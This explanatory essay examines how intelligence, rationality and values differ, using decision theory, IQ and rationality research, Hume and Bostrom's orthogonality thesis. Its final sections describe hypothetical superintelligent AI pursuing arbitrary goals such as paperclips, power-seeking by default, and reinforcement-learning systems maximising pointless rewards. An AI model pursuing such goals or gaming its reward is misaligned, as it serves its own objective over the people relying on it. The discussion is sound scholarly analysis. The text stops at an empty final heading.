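# Intelligence, rationality and values, and why smarter agents are not automatically better at resolving conflict

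## What intelligence, rationality, values and conflict are

Intelligence, rationality and values are three different properties of an agent (a person, organisation or machine that makes choices). Intelligence is how much the agent can work out, rationality is how well it forms beliefs and chooses means to its ends, and values are what it wants. People often confuse the three when they explain a long war, strike or family feud by saying that cleverer parties would have settled it by now.

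In 2018 a group of psychologists considered a broad version of that thought in a *Journal of Intelligence* symposium. They were asked why so many grave problems remain if intelligence really helps people adapt to the world and IQs rose by 30 points or more in a century. Sternberg (2018) opened the symposium with *Speculations on the Role of Successful Intelligence in Solving Contemporary World Problems*, listing climate change, pollution, widening income gaps, organised violence and terrorism among these problems. Sternberg warned that the essays would be speculative because nobody had validated data on how mental abilities relate to problems of that size.

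Researchers call the rise in IQ scores the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* pooled 271 samples, covering almost 4 million people in 31 countries from 1909 to 2013. Scores rose 0.28 points a year on full tests, 0.41 on abstract reasoning and 0.21 on questions that draw on learned knowledge. Published averages don't show the rise because test publishers keep resetting the average to 100. On the norms of a century ago, today's average scorer would get about 130. Only about 3% of Americans score above that, according to *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, a statement signed by 52 professors. The gains have shrunk since the 1980s, and *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* lists several countries, including Denmark, Finland and the United States, where scores have stalled or fallen.

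Researchers still dispute whether people became more intelligent or only better at certain kinds of test question. In *To g or Not to g?*, Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026) analysed the scores of 1,187 children tested in Louisville, Kentucky, between 1957 and 1999. They found the familiar gain of three points a decade, but the gains on separate parts of the test did not line up with how strongly each part reflects general ability (*g*, the factor that all the parts share). Some researchers call such gains hollow. Giangrande and colleagues disagree, arguing that the damage from iodine deficiency does not line up neatly with *g* either, yet nobody dismisses it. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a meta-analysis running to 2025, reports yearly changes from −0.11 to +0.30 points depending on the ability, and also that the tests have changed enough to make generations hard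 to compare. If the sceptics are right, the symposium's puzzle loses part of its premise, that people became more intelligent.

The contributors who accepted the premise gave different explanations. *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance* raises the possibility that problems have grown faster than IQs, and adds that experts who know a solution often lack the power to carry it out. Sternberg (2018), in a closing editorial, *Why Real-World Problems Go Unresolved and What We Can Do about It*, blamed schools and tests that reward memory and analysis and so crowd out creativity, practical sense and wisdom. Stanovich (2018), in *How to Think Rationally about World Problems*, replied that many of the problems, including hunger and violence, have shrunk. He attributed some of the remaining problems to poor rationality, which a higher IQ does not fix, and much of the rest to clashing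 values, where the word "solution" may not apply.

### The three properties

In this report, intelligence means the capacity to solve problems and work out consequences, which in people is roughly what IQ tests measure. This is one of many definitions. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) cites a 1986 survey in which two dozen experts gave two dozen different answers. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) reviews six rival definitions and finds none that the field accepts for comparing people with machines. A group of 52 professors defined intelligence as a list of abilities, namely reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. Gignac and Szodorai prefer to define it as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a new goal. "Maximal" refers to what someone can do on a test when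 trying their hardest, which is not how people go about their daily lives.

A broader definition is popular in computer science. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition usefully leaves the goals open, but it also counts good judgement as part of intelligence, so a highly intelligent agent who keeps choosing badly is almost a contradiction in terms. Stanovich points out that IQ tests do not assess judgement or decision-making, so anyone who adopts the broad definition and then cites IQ data is using "intelligence" in two different senses.

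Rationality comes in two kinds. Epistemic rationality means holding beliefs, and degrees of confidence, that fit the available evidence. Instrumental rationality means choosing the actions that best serve one's goals, given one's beliefs. Stanovich, borrowing from the psychologist Ken Manktelow, summarizes epistemic rationality as being about what is true and instrumental rationality as being about what to do.

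An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) shows the difference between instrumental and epistemic rationality. A woman wants a gin and tonic, and mixes tonic with petrol, thinking it is gin. Her choice is coherent given her belief, but whether the belief was epistemically rational depends on her evidence. If a prankster had filled a sealed gin bottle with petrol, she would have made neither kind of mistake, even though she didn't get the drink she wanted.

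Values are what an agent wants for its own sake, and how it weighs those things against each other. They can be unselfish, as when a parent would rather die than let a child die. They can also be immoral, and the same entry describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows which button will do it. Pressing the button fits everything he believes and wants. Some philosophers hold that what people ought to do depends on what is really valuable, so they would say he ought not to press it. But it would be wrong to call him instrumentally irrational, because the fault is in his goal.

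### A model with four parts

Decision theory, the formal study of choice, offers a simple model that separates these properties. An agent has beliefs, represented as probabilities, and values, represented as utilities, which are numbers that measure how much it prefers one outcome to another. It also has a rule for choosing and a limited capacity to compute. In this model, epistemic rationality is how well the probabilities fit the evidence, instrumental rationality is how well the rule serves the agent's values, and intelligence is how much the agent can compute.

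The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

Here A is the act, o ranges over the possible outcomes, P(o | A) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* applies the formula to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk when the chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but has to carry it, which is worth 5 whether or not it rains. Without it, the walker gets wet if it rains, which is worth 0, or stays dry with nothing to carry if it doesn't, which is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker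 should take it.

Each change below alters only one part of that problem. The change of values comes from the encyclopedia, and the other two changes use the same numbers.

| What changes | Score for taking | Score for leaving | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 5 | 4 | Take |
| Beliefs: the chance of rain is 0.4 | 5 | 6 | Leave |
| Values: encumbered 4, wet 2, free 8 | 4 | 4.4 | Leave |
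| Rule: go by the best possible outcome | 5 | 10 | Leave |

An observer who saw only that the walker left the umbrella at home could not tell which of the three had changed. In the row for values, both sets of utilities rank the outcomes in the same order, with dry and free at the top and wet at the bottom, but the distances between the outcomes differ. Two people can therefore agree on what is best and what is worst and still make opposite choices, because they trade the goods off at different rates.

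Limited computing power does not matter in the umbrella problem, which is small, but it does in chess. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes a chess program that will choose the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. The program has the right information and the right goal, and lacks only the computing capacity to choose in time. Since computation takes time, no agent in a complicated world can maximise expected utility perfectly. The most we can require is that an agent do as well as its resources allow, a standard known as bounded optimality.

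People often do not choose as the model prescribes, and philosophers dispute whether they always should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the theory's rivals, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), counts aversion to risk and the difficulty of comparing some goods among the main challenges. A more important caution for explaining conflict is that the model's parts may not vary independently in real people. They vary separately in the model because the formula takes them as separate inputs, and *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) lists the independence of probabilities and utilities among the beliefs that spread with the theory. In a real person, a wish may influence a belief and a poor memory may leave that belief unchecked, so the degree of independence has to be measured.

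### Disagreement and costly conflict

Suppose two walkers, Ann and Ben, share one umbrella and must decide together whether to bring it. Both have the original utilities, but Ann puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and Ben at 0.4, so Ann wants the umbrella and Ben does not. This is a factual disagreement, which is a dispute over what is true or what an action will cause. They could settle it with a forecast they both trust.

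Now let both accept 0.6, but give Ben the second set of utilities, on which a soaking matters less beside the pleasure of free hands. They still disagree, and this time they have a value conflict: a dispute that would remain if the parties agreed on all the facts. (Better information can sometimes make such a conflict idle. Ann's utilities favour the umbrella once the chance of rain passes one half, Ben's once it passes two thirds. If the forecast moved to 0.9, they would have nothing left to argue about, though neither would have changed in what they want.)

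Stanovich makes this distinction among the world's problems. Nearly everyone would eliminate poverty if they could. But nobody can minimize pollution and maximize economic output at the same time, and people disagree about how much output to give up to reduce pollution.

A dispute of either kind may do no harm, since Ann and Ben can settle it by tossing a coin. Conflict is costly when it ends in an outcome worse for every party than some other outcome they could have reached, as when the two argue until dark and nobody gets a walk. This definition follows Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay on whether very capable AI systems would fight, and it applies equally well to people and states. It leaves out some cases in which a party values its enemy's suffering for its own sake, because that party may prefer the fight to any alternative, and then there is no outcome that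 both sides would rather have.

Agents can end up in harmful conflict even when all of them reason well. The classic example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect and cannot make a binding agreement. For instance, two crews might fish the same water, where cooperating means holding back and defecting means overfishing. The first number in each cell is crew A's utility and the second is crew B's.

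| | B holds back | B overfishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A overfishes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let q be the probability, in crew A's judgement, that B will hold back. If A holds back too, its expected utility is 3q. If A overfishes, it is 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Overfishing comes out ahead by 1 + q, which is positive whatever q may be. Crew B can do the same sum. Both overfish and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. (The reasoning assumes that A's choice neither influences B's nor gives any evidence about it.)

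Mutual overfishing is an equilibrium because neither crew, knowing what the other will do, can do better by changing its own choice alone. A crew that switched to holding back would see its payoff drop from 1 to 0. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, since either crew could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by overfishing. So an equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. A situation like this, where each party gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate, is called a social dilemma.

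### The argument, and a test for it

The case against expecting cleverer parties to settle their conflicts runs as follows.

1. Intelligence, rationality and values can vary separately.
2. Conflict can arise from a fault or a difference in any of them, or from the situation.
3. So raising one of them need not end a conflict.

The conclusion is only that smarter agents need not be better at resolving conflict. It does not follow that irrationality, differing values and emotional instability (a lasting tendency to frequent, strong negative emotion) explain many conflicts better than lack of intelligence does, although the two claims are often made together. A possible cause can still be rare, and only evidence about actual conflicts can show how much each cause explains. The opening premise holds in the model because the model is built that way. For people, it depends partly on measured correlations,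 and philosophers still argue over whether an agent's goals are independent of its intelligence.

For a particular conflict there is a simple test. Change one factor, hold the rest fixed, and ask whether the conflict would end.

More computing power would not change what the fishing crews do, because the calculation was easy and they had already got it right. Better beliefs about each other would not change it either, because overfishing earns a crew more for every value of q. Better instrumental rationality can even make things worse. Two crews that hold back out of habit earn 3 each, but if they start doing the calculation, they will both overfish and earn 1 each. The conflict would end if each crew came to care about both crews' gains equally. Holding back would then score 6 and overfishing 5 if the other crew held back, and 5 and 2 if it did not. The conflict would also end if the crews'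 values stayed the same and an outside authority reliably fined each crew more than 2 for overfishing.

Changing either the values or the situation would resolve the conflict here, so the test identifies remedies, not a single true cause. It can also miss differences that matter. If Ann and Ben differ over both the chance of rain and the utilities, correcting only one difference leaves them at odds, and someone who tried the changes one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

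Stanovich applies the same kind of test to a whole population, using a thought experiment from the psychologist Jonathan Baron. Everyone in North America takes a harmless pill at bedtime and wakes with one more slot in working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. Stanovich expects that little would change. People would still misjudge risks, make poor investments and use treatments that do not work, only faster. Better skills of belief and choice, by contrast, might improve their lives. Nobody has run this experiment, and one night gives the extra capacity little time to improve learning. Still, the pill changes only capacity, whereas the Flynn effect's rise in test scores coincided with a century of changes in schooling, weapons, governments and world population. Stanovich also suspects that the spread of scientific thinking helped push the scores up. The historical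 record therefore cannot show how a rise in intelligence alone would have affected the problems on Sternberg's list.

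## How far intelligence and rationality come apart in people

Stanovich doubts that the overnight memory pill would change much because, in his model, extra working memory improves only one of the three sets of processes behind good thinking. He calls each set a "mind", though all three belong to the same person. The autonomous mind consists of fast processes that run without deliberate attention, such as reading a familiar word. The algorithmic mind, which the pill would improve, carries out slow, effortful thought. Its key function is decoupling, which means keeping a supposition separate from what one takes to be real, to work out what would follow if it were true. The reflective mind consists of a person's goals and habits of belief and choice. Its key function is to detect when an automatic response needs interrupting and to start the slower thinking.

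On this account, IQ tests mostly measure the algorithmic mind. People's reflective minds differ in their thinking dispositions, meaning how they are inclined to think rather than how well they can. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, give as examples the tendencies to collect information before making up one's mind and to match the strength of an opinion to the evidence for it. They treat rationality as broader than intelligence because rational belief and choice require both capacity and inclination.

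### The bat and the ball

A problem from the psychologist Shane Frederick illustrates the model. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

For most people 10 cents comes to mind at once. But a 10-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20. If b is the price of the ball in dollars, then

b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10

so 2b = 0.10, and the ball costs 5 cents.

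In the model, autonomous processes produce the answer of 10 cents. The reflective mind determines whether the person doubts it, and the algorithmic mind determines whether they can then remember the prices while redoing the sum. Because the sum is easy, Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, blame the error on people not thinking far enough to notice it. They add that large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard answered 10 cents.

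Failing to notice mistakes explains only some of them, though. Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, gave 4,407 people eight problems of this kind. In one, a drill and a hammer cost $330 together, and the drill costs $300 more than the hammer. 26% correctly answered that the hammer costs $15, while 67% said $30. The researchers later told people which problems they had got wrong and let them try again. The average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9, so people fixed fewer than a quarter of their mistakes even though they no longer had to spot them. Some may not have bothered the second time, but many probably could not work out the answer.

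Other errors come from missing knowledge. Stanovich and West's example is a virus that infects 1 person in 1,000. A test always detects it, but also gives a positive result for 5% of the people who don't have it. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how likely are they to have the virus? The most common answer is 95%, but the correct answer is about 2%. Of 1,000 people, one has the virus and about 50 of the others test positive without having it, so only about 1 in 51 people who test positive is infected. Someone who has never learned to compare true positives with false ones may think for a long time and still say 95%.

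There is also evidence that good thinkers don't always have the same bad first impulse as everyone else and then overrule it. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which people with higher intelligence scores more often had the right answer as their first intuition. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (Glöckner and Jekel, 2026) analysed the choices of 249 people in tasks that contained no trap but required them to combine several imperfect clues. People who did well on bat-and-ball problems also chose more rationally in these tasks, but the same mathematical model of how people combine clues best fit both high and low scorers. The high scorers seemed to use the same process more consistently.

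### What Stanovich's test measures

Stanovich argues that IQ tests miss the reflective mind, largely because they measure maximum rather than typical performance. The bat-and-ball problem shows more about what people do when they aren't warned to try hard. It also prompts a tempting wrong answer, which IQ questions rarely do.

Stanovich points to another difference, which is that the instructions on an IQ test settle how to read each problem. Tests of rationality often leave this open. In one, people learn that a sample contains 996 women and 4 men. They read a description of one randomly chosen member, which fits a stereotype of men, and judge whether that person is more likely to be a man or a woman. They can treat this as a story about a person or as a problem in statistics, and the test measures which they do. (The statistical answer is "woman", unless the description fits men more than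 249 times as often as it fits women.)

*The Rationality Quotient* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2016) collects tasks like these into the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), which has 20 subtests. Several test instrumental rationality, such as whether someone's choice changes when the same options are described as losses instead of gains, or whether they put a quick reward ahead of their long-term well-being. Others test epistemic rationality, including whether people are overconfident, explain away chance events, or neglect base rates (how common something is overall). The CART also covers knowledge of probability and scientific reasoning, and false beliefs that interfere with rational thinking, such as superstitions and conspiracy theories.

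The CART measures thinking dispositions only through supplementary questionnaires. Stanovich and his colleagues leave them out of the main measure because a person can have too much of a disposition, but not too much skill at probability. A good score depends on knowledge and computing capacity as well as the reflective mind, so the test's design should produce some correlation with IQ.

### Baron's wider definition of intelligence

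In *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems*, also in Sternberg's symposium, Baron (2018) counts thinking dispositions as part of intelligence. He had argued in a 1985 book that intelligence is the set of general traits, both capacities and dispositions, that help people achieve their rational goals, whatever those are. He saw no reason to exclude perseverance and open-mindedness, which fit that definition.

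Baron argues that IQ tests don't exclude them either, and an old training experiment by the psychologist Otto Selz supports him. Selz trained children aged 11 to 13 for an hour on each of two days to fill in missing words in stories. The children learned to check every candidate word against the requirements of the task. Afterwards they did much better on the other parts of an intelligence test, including verbal analogies and number series, improving about as much as on the task they had practised. Two hours of training can hardly have increased their mental capacity, so they had more likely picked up a habit of checking that raised their scores.

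Baron cares most about actively open-minded thinking, the disposition to search fairly for evidence against one's favoured view and to adjust confidence accordingly. The idea rests on a simple theory of thinking, in which people search for possibilities (candidate answers), evidence, and goals (the criteria that determine how the evidence bears on each possibility). They then make inferences, strengthening some possibilities and weakening others, and often search again.

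Suppose a factory manager is deciding what to offer striking workers. The possibilities include higher pay, safer machines and a new foreman. Her evidence includes the union's letters and the accident book, and her goals are to reopen soon and keep costs down. If she already favours a pay rise, a fair search means looking for signs that it would not end the strike. A fair inference means not discounting the accident book just because it counts against her plan.

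Baron's rule is that she should keep searching only while the expected benefit exceeds the cost. If a day of interviews has a 10% chance of leading her to an offer that is $50,000 better for her, it is worth 0.1 × $50,000 = $5,000, and she should hold the interviews if they cost less than that. Her confidence should depend on how strongly the evidence favors one side and how thoroughly she or someone else has examined it. A person may reasonably hold an opinion without having looked into the matter, but should not hold it firmly.

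In a study that Baron describes, David Perkins and colleagues asked students to write down their thoughts on questions such as whether more money for public schools would improve teaching. Most students gave more arguments for their own side. When the researchers asked them to try harder on both sides, they added very few arguments for their own view but many for the opposing one. The students had been able to think of opposing arguments from the start but were not disposed to look for them until asked.

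Psychologists usually measure actively open-minded thinking with questionnaires, in which people agree or disagree with statements such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness." According to Stanovich and Toplak, the scores predict performance on many tests of biased judgement, often after researchers allow for cognitive ability. The additional contribution can be small. In one study that Burgoyne and colleagues cite, thinking dispositions explained 3% of the variation in rationality beyond what scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test, explained.

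Stanovich and Toplak also found a weakness in their own questionnaire items. Many asked whether people should revise a "belief" in the light of evidence. Religious respondents may have thought of their faith, and secular ones of something easier to give up. When other researchers replaced "belief" with "opinion", the correlation between open-mindedness and religious belief shrank from −.42 to −.20. The scores also do not predict who avoids myside bias (seeking, producing and judging evidence in a way that favours what one already believes), even though open-minded thinking ought to prevent it.

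### What the pill case proves

Baron and Stanovich expect the pill in Baron's thought experiment to have the same effects, but they define intelligence differently. Stanovich's retelling describes the pill as a drug that increases intelligence. On Baron's definition, intelligence includes dispositions as well as capacities, and the pill increases only capacities. Baron can therefore take the case to show that one part of intelligence achieves little without another, while Stanovich can take it to show that intelligence achieves little without rationality.

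The case proves only that capacity and good judgement are different concepts, because we can coherently imagine everyone's capacity rising while their judgement stays the same. Imagining this is not evidence that it would happen. Over years instead of one night, the extra capacity might well improve judgement too, since Baron himself suggests that high capacity may help people learn to think effectively. We need measurements to find out how closely the two go together in practice.

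### How strongly intelligence and rationality correlate

Stanovich and West report correlations of roughly .20 to .35 between intelligence and many single tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning. A correlation of 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other, at least along a straight line, and a correlation of 1 means that it predicts the other perfectly. They conclude that a high IQ does not protect people against many kinds of irrational thought.

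Those figures are probably too low, because luck affects test scores. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. If both tests contain random error, the correlation between them shrinks:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Unreliable tests of bias can drastically weaken the observed correlation between bias and IQ. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (Berthet and de Gardelle, 2023) reviewed 108 studies of individual differences in bias. Most of the studies that could have reported reliability did not. Where it was reported, reliability was mostly acceptable, but it was repeatedly poor for framing effects and for the sunk-cost fallacy (continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it). A two-question test of the sunk-cost fallacy had a reliability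 of 0.03. Its observed correlation with an IQ test whose reliability is 0.85 would be only about 0.16 even if the two tests measured exactly the same trait. Testing only university students also lowers correlations, because their IQs differ less than those of the general public.

One remedy is to give people several tests and estimate a latent factor, which is whatever the tests have in common. This reduces random error in the same way as averaging the readings of several imprecise thermometers. Each thermometer has a different error, so the average is a better guide to the temperature than any single reading.

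Burgoyne and colleagues gave 331 people aged 18 to 35, from Georgia Tech and the city of Atlanta, ten tests of cognitive ability and four of rationality. One of the four was the task with 996 women and 4 men. Another used problems like the one about Linda, whose description suggests a feminist activist. People judged whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In a third test, people saw four cards marked A, D, 4 and 7, along with the rule that a card with an A on one side has an even number on the other, and had to pick the two cards that could prove the rule false. The right choice is A and 7, but many people pick the 4, which can't break the rule whatever is on its back.

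These problems mislead people enough that average scores were below chance. The average was 2.3 out of 7 on the Linda problems, where guessing would give 3.5, and 0.7 out of 10 on the card problems, where picking two cards at random would give 1.7.

On the fourth test, which contained problems like the one about the virus, people who did better on the other tests gave answers further from the truth. Burgoyne and colleagues took this as possible evidence against a single underlying ability, and dropped the test. The scoring may partly explain the result. In one item the right answer was 67% and the tempting wrong one 99.5%, so someone who guessed 50% would have come closer than someone who understood half the problem. Still, Stanovich and West use this type of problem to explain what rational thinking is, and a rationality factor that includes it would be hard to interpret.

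The latent rationality factor from the remaining three tests had a correlation of .54 with general intelligence. The model fitted the data significantly worse when the researchers fixed the correlation at 1, so the two factors are not the same. The raw correlations were lower. For example, the task about women and men had a correlation of .33 with a standard test of abstract reasoning. Those two tests had reliabilities of .46 and .81, so the formula above gives a corrected correlation of .33 / √(.46 × .81) = .54, the same as the estimated correlation between the factors. But the rationality factor is narrow. It accounts for 74% of the variation in scores on the Linda problems and only 11% on the cards, so it mainly reflects judgements of probability.

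Burgoyne and colleagues also measured attention control, the ability to keep one's thoughts on a goal despite distractions and automatic reactions. In one task, an asterisk flashes on one side of a screen, and people must look to the other side to catch a letter before it disappears. Working memory had a correlation of .44 with rationality, but this fell to .10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, once the researchers accounted for attention control. If that reflects cause and effect, Baron and Stanovich are right about the pill, because an extra memory slot would do little for someone who still cannot resist the first answer that occurs to them, though a pill for attention control might help a good deal. However, attention control was hard to separate from fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, and the researchers had to remove one attention test to tell the two apart.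 With that test removed, attention control explained only part of the link between fluid intelligence and rationality, which fell from .56 to .32.

### The case for a single ability

Other researchers think the overlap is much larger. In a review of *The Rationality Quotient*, Ritchie (2017) noted that the book's own data show a correlation of .695 between the full CART and a short set of verbal ability tests, or about 48% shared variance before any correction for unreliability. Ritchie found this hard to reconcile with the claim that IQ tests ignore rationality.

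*Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Timothy Bates of the University of Edinburgh analysed data on 1,570 people from a study of twins in Brisbane. Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so a trait in which identical twins are more alike is probably partly genetic. Intelligence and rationality were both strongly heritable and shared much of their genetic influence. Bates, who called the rationality measure "a great little IQ test", found that a single general factor accounted for scores on both, and that adding a separate factor for rationality did not improve the fit.

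That measure was a handful of bat-and-ball problems, which are weak evidence for a conclusion about rationality as a whole. They are also arithmetic problems, and the ability tests included numerical reasoning. The genetic result is consistent with either capacity or disposition, since personality traits are heritable too.

Meyer and colleagues tested whether such problems measure anything besides mathematical ability. Two members of the team had previously argued that they do not. The correlation with an ordinary maths test was indeed very high, at .88 after correction for unreliability. But two factors described the scores better than one. The bat-and-ball problems were worse than the maths test at predicting plain arithmetic and much better at predicting who would fall for trick questions that involve no maths. They were also better at predicting who rejects the paranormal. (They predicted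 patience and attitudes to risk better too, but a taste for waiting or gambling may partly be a matter of values.)

Another criticism is that rationality may not be a single trait that intelligence could correlate with. Stankov (2017), in *Overemphasized "g"*, describes a study of seven biases in which the average correlation between biases was .06. The tests were reliable enough that random error cannot be the main reason. The biases formed two factors instead of one, and these had an average correlation of .17 with intelligence. Erceg, Galić and Bubić (2022), in *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, found a single factor in each of two studies, but it was weak. Its strongest correlates were skill with numbers and actively open-minded thinking, so the little that the tasks had in common came from both a capacity and a disposition.

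The table shows what percentage of people with above-average ability would be below average in rationality at each of these correlations, assuming both traits follow a bell curve. With no correlation, the figure would be 50%.

| Measure of rationality | Correlation with ability | Share of above-average people who are below average in rationality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two factors from seven biases | .17 | 45% |
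| Single reasoning tests | .20 to .35 | 39% to 44% |
| Latent factor from three tests | .54 | 32% |
| Full CART | .695 | 26% |
| Bat-and-ball problems, against maths, corrected | .88 | 16% |

Much of the disagreement over the size of the correlation comes from the choice of test. The highest correlations come from arithmetic puzzles or a broad test that rewards knowledge. On all these figures, more intelligent people are more rational on average, but a sizeable minority of them are not. This is enough for the argument that smarter parties won't necessarily settle their conflicts. The claim that intelligence has little to do with rationality would hold only if the correlations in the top two rows were typical, which they aren't for broad measures of rationality.

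### Words and data

Baron and Stanovich disagree almost entirely about what the word "intelligence" should cover. Both think that capacity is not enough without the right dispositions, and that people can learn to reason better. No correlation could settle whether open-mindedness counts as intelligence. This report uses the word only for capacity, which has the practical advantage of roughly matching what IQ tests measure, though Selz's experiment suggests that dispositions partly affect the scores too.

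Bates and Ritchie disagree with Stanovich about whether a rationality test provides any information about a person that an IQ test does not, a question that data can settle. Ritchie complains that the book on the CART expressly sets this question aside. Evidence from other tests suggests that rationality tests do provide some additional information. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues in which people who made better decisions on a set of laboratory tasks reported fewer bad outcomes in their lives, even after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence.

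Intelligence and rationality would be different things even if they were perfectly correlated. Taller people tend to be heavier, but a diet reduces weight without changing height. Similarly, training might improve someone's judgement without increasing their mental capacity. Baron describes a sixteen-session course in which Perkins and colleagues taught high-school students to look for arguments on both sides of an issue. The course nearly doubled the number of arguments students gave against their own position.

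## Whether greater intelligence or rationality changes what an agent values

Perkins and colleagues taught a course that made students better at arguing against their own views. It did not aim to change what the students wanted, but better thinking might also do that. If sufficiently intelligent or rational people all came to want the same things, conflicts over values would fade as ability rose. The premise that intelligence and values can vary separately would then be false for the agents people expect to settle their conflicts.

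### Hume on reason and desire

The classic argument that reasoning cannot supply values comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He argued that reasoning reveals only how ideas relate to each other and what causes what. For example, a merchant adds up an account to find out how much he owes, but the total affects what he does only because he wants to clear the debt. Similarly, learning that one thing causes another won't motivate someone who cares about neither.

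Hume inferred that reason cannot oppose a desire either, because only a contrary impulse can do that, and reason has no impulse of its own. He also argued that a desire cannot be false, because, unlike a belief, it doesn't represent anything. He therefore thought a desire could be called unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief, as when someone wants a fruit they wrongly think is delicious, or when it leads someone to choose means that won't work. Even then, the mistake is in the belief. Without such a mistake, Hume held, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger, or to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger slight discomfort.

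People often feel that reason restrains their passions. Hume's explanation was that some desires, including benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. On this view, a union leader who calmly ends a strike because families are going hungry is motivated by concern for them, and uses her intelligence only to work out that ending the strike would feed them.

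### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) made a similar claim about artificial agents and called it the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, a goal pursued for its own sake. A machine far more intelligent than any human might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach, or to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. This definition covers both capacity and much of instrumental rationality, so if the thesis is true, neither guarantees good values.

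The thesis does not depend on Hume's theory. Even if some beliefs can motivate people without a desire, a strong enough desire might override those beliefs, or a very intelligent agent might never acquire them.

The main argument for the thesis is that searching for a good plan works the same way whatever the plan is for. In the formula for expected utility, one can change the utilities without changing anything else. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, challenges anyone who disagrees to name a goal that no effective agent could have. If there were such a goal, a human society that tried to build an agent with it would be bound to fail, even with a million years, vast resources and every incentive to succeed, such as a threat of destruction if it didn't. For most goals this is hard to believe.

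Armstrong admits that the thesis is not literally true. An agent that wanted to be much less intelligent would not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had it. Bostrom makes similar exceptions, noting that a very simple mind might not be able to hold a complicated goal.

A more common misunderstanding concerns probability. Bostrom's claim is about which agents are logically possible, and he says in a footnote that it doesn't make any of them easy to build. But "orthogonal" can also mean "uncorrelated", and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers slide from one meaning to the other. If G is a goal and I a level of intelligence, the two claims are:

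- Possibility: an agent with both I and G could exist.
- Independence: P(G | I) = P(G), so learning how intelligent an agent is tells us nothing about whether it has goal G.

Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 highly intelligent agents were kind and the other cared only about paperclips. The possibility claim would then be true, but the independence claim would be false. When the essay's author polled readers, 14 of 16 took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals are at most extremely weakly related. In a poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about possibility, so the confusion may be less common than the first poll suggests.

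The essay also gives reasons to expect a correlation between intelligence and values. Most people who build AI want its motives to be compatible with human life, and a system may need some real sense of social responsibility to model social behaviour well. Bostrom's view of which goals are likely is less comforting. He thinks simple goals, such as counting sand, would be easier to build into a machine than human ones. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the weaker claim that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal.

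*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that a complete separation of intelligence and values is highly unrealistic. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to keep organisms alive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a good reason to expect intelligence and values to be connected in animals and people, but a weaker reason to think that every intelligent agent must have such values. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, points to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward that its designers specify. These systems have become very good at collecting pointless rewards, such as points for going round in circles in a video game. Dung leaves open whether a system could also learn the wide range of abilities needed in the real world by pursuing pointless rewards. If learning did require certain goals, the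 thesis would have to be narrowed. Even then, two agents that both wanted to survive could fight over the same food.

### Whether full rationality includes morality

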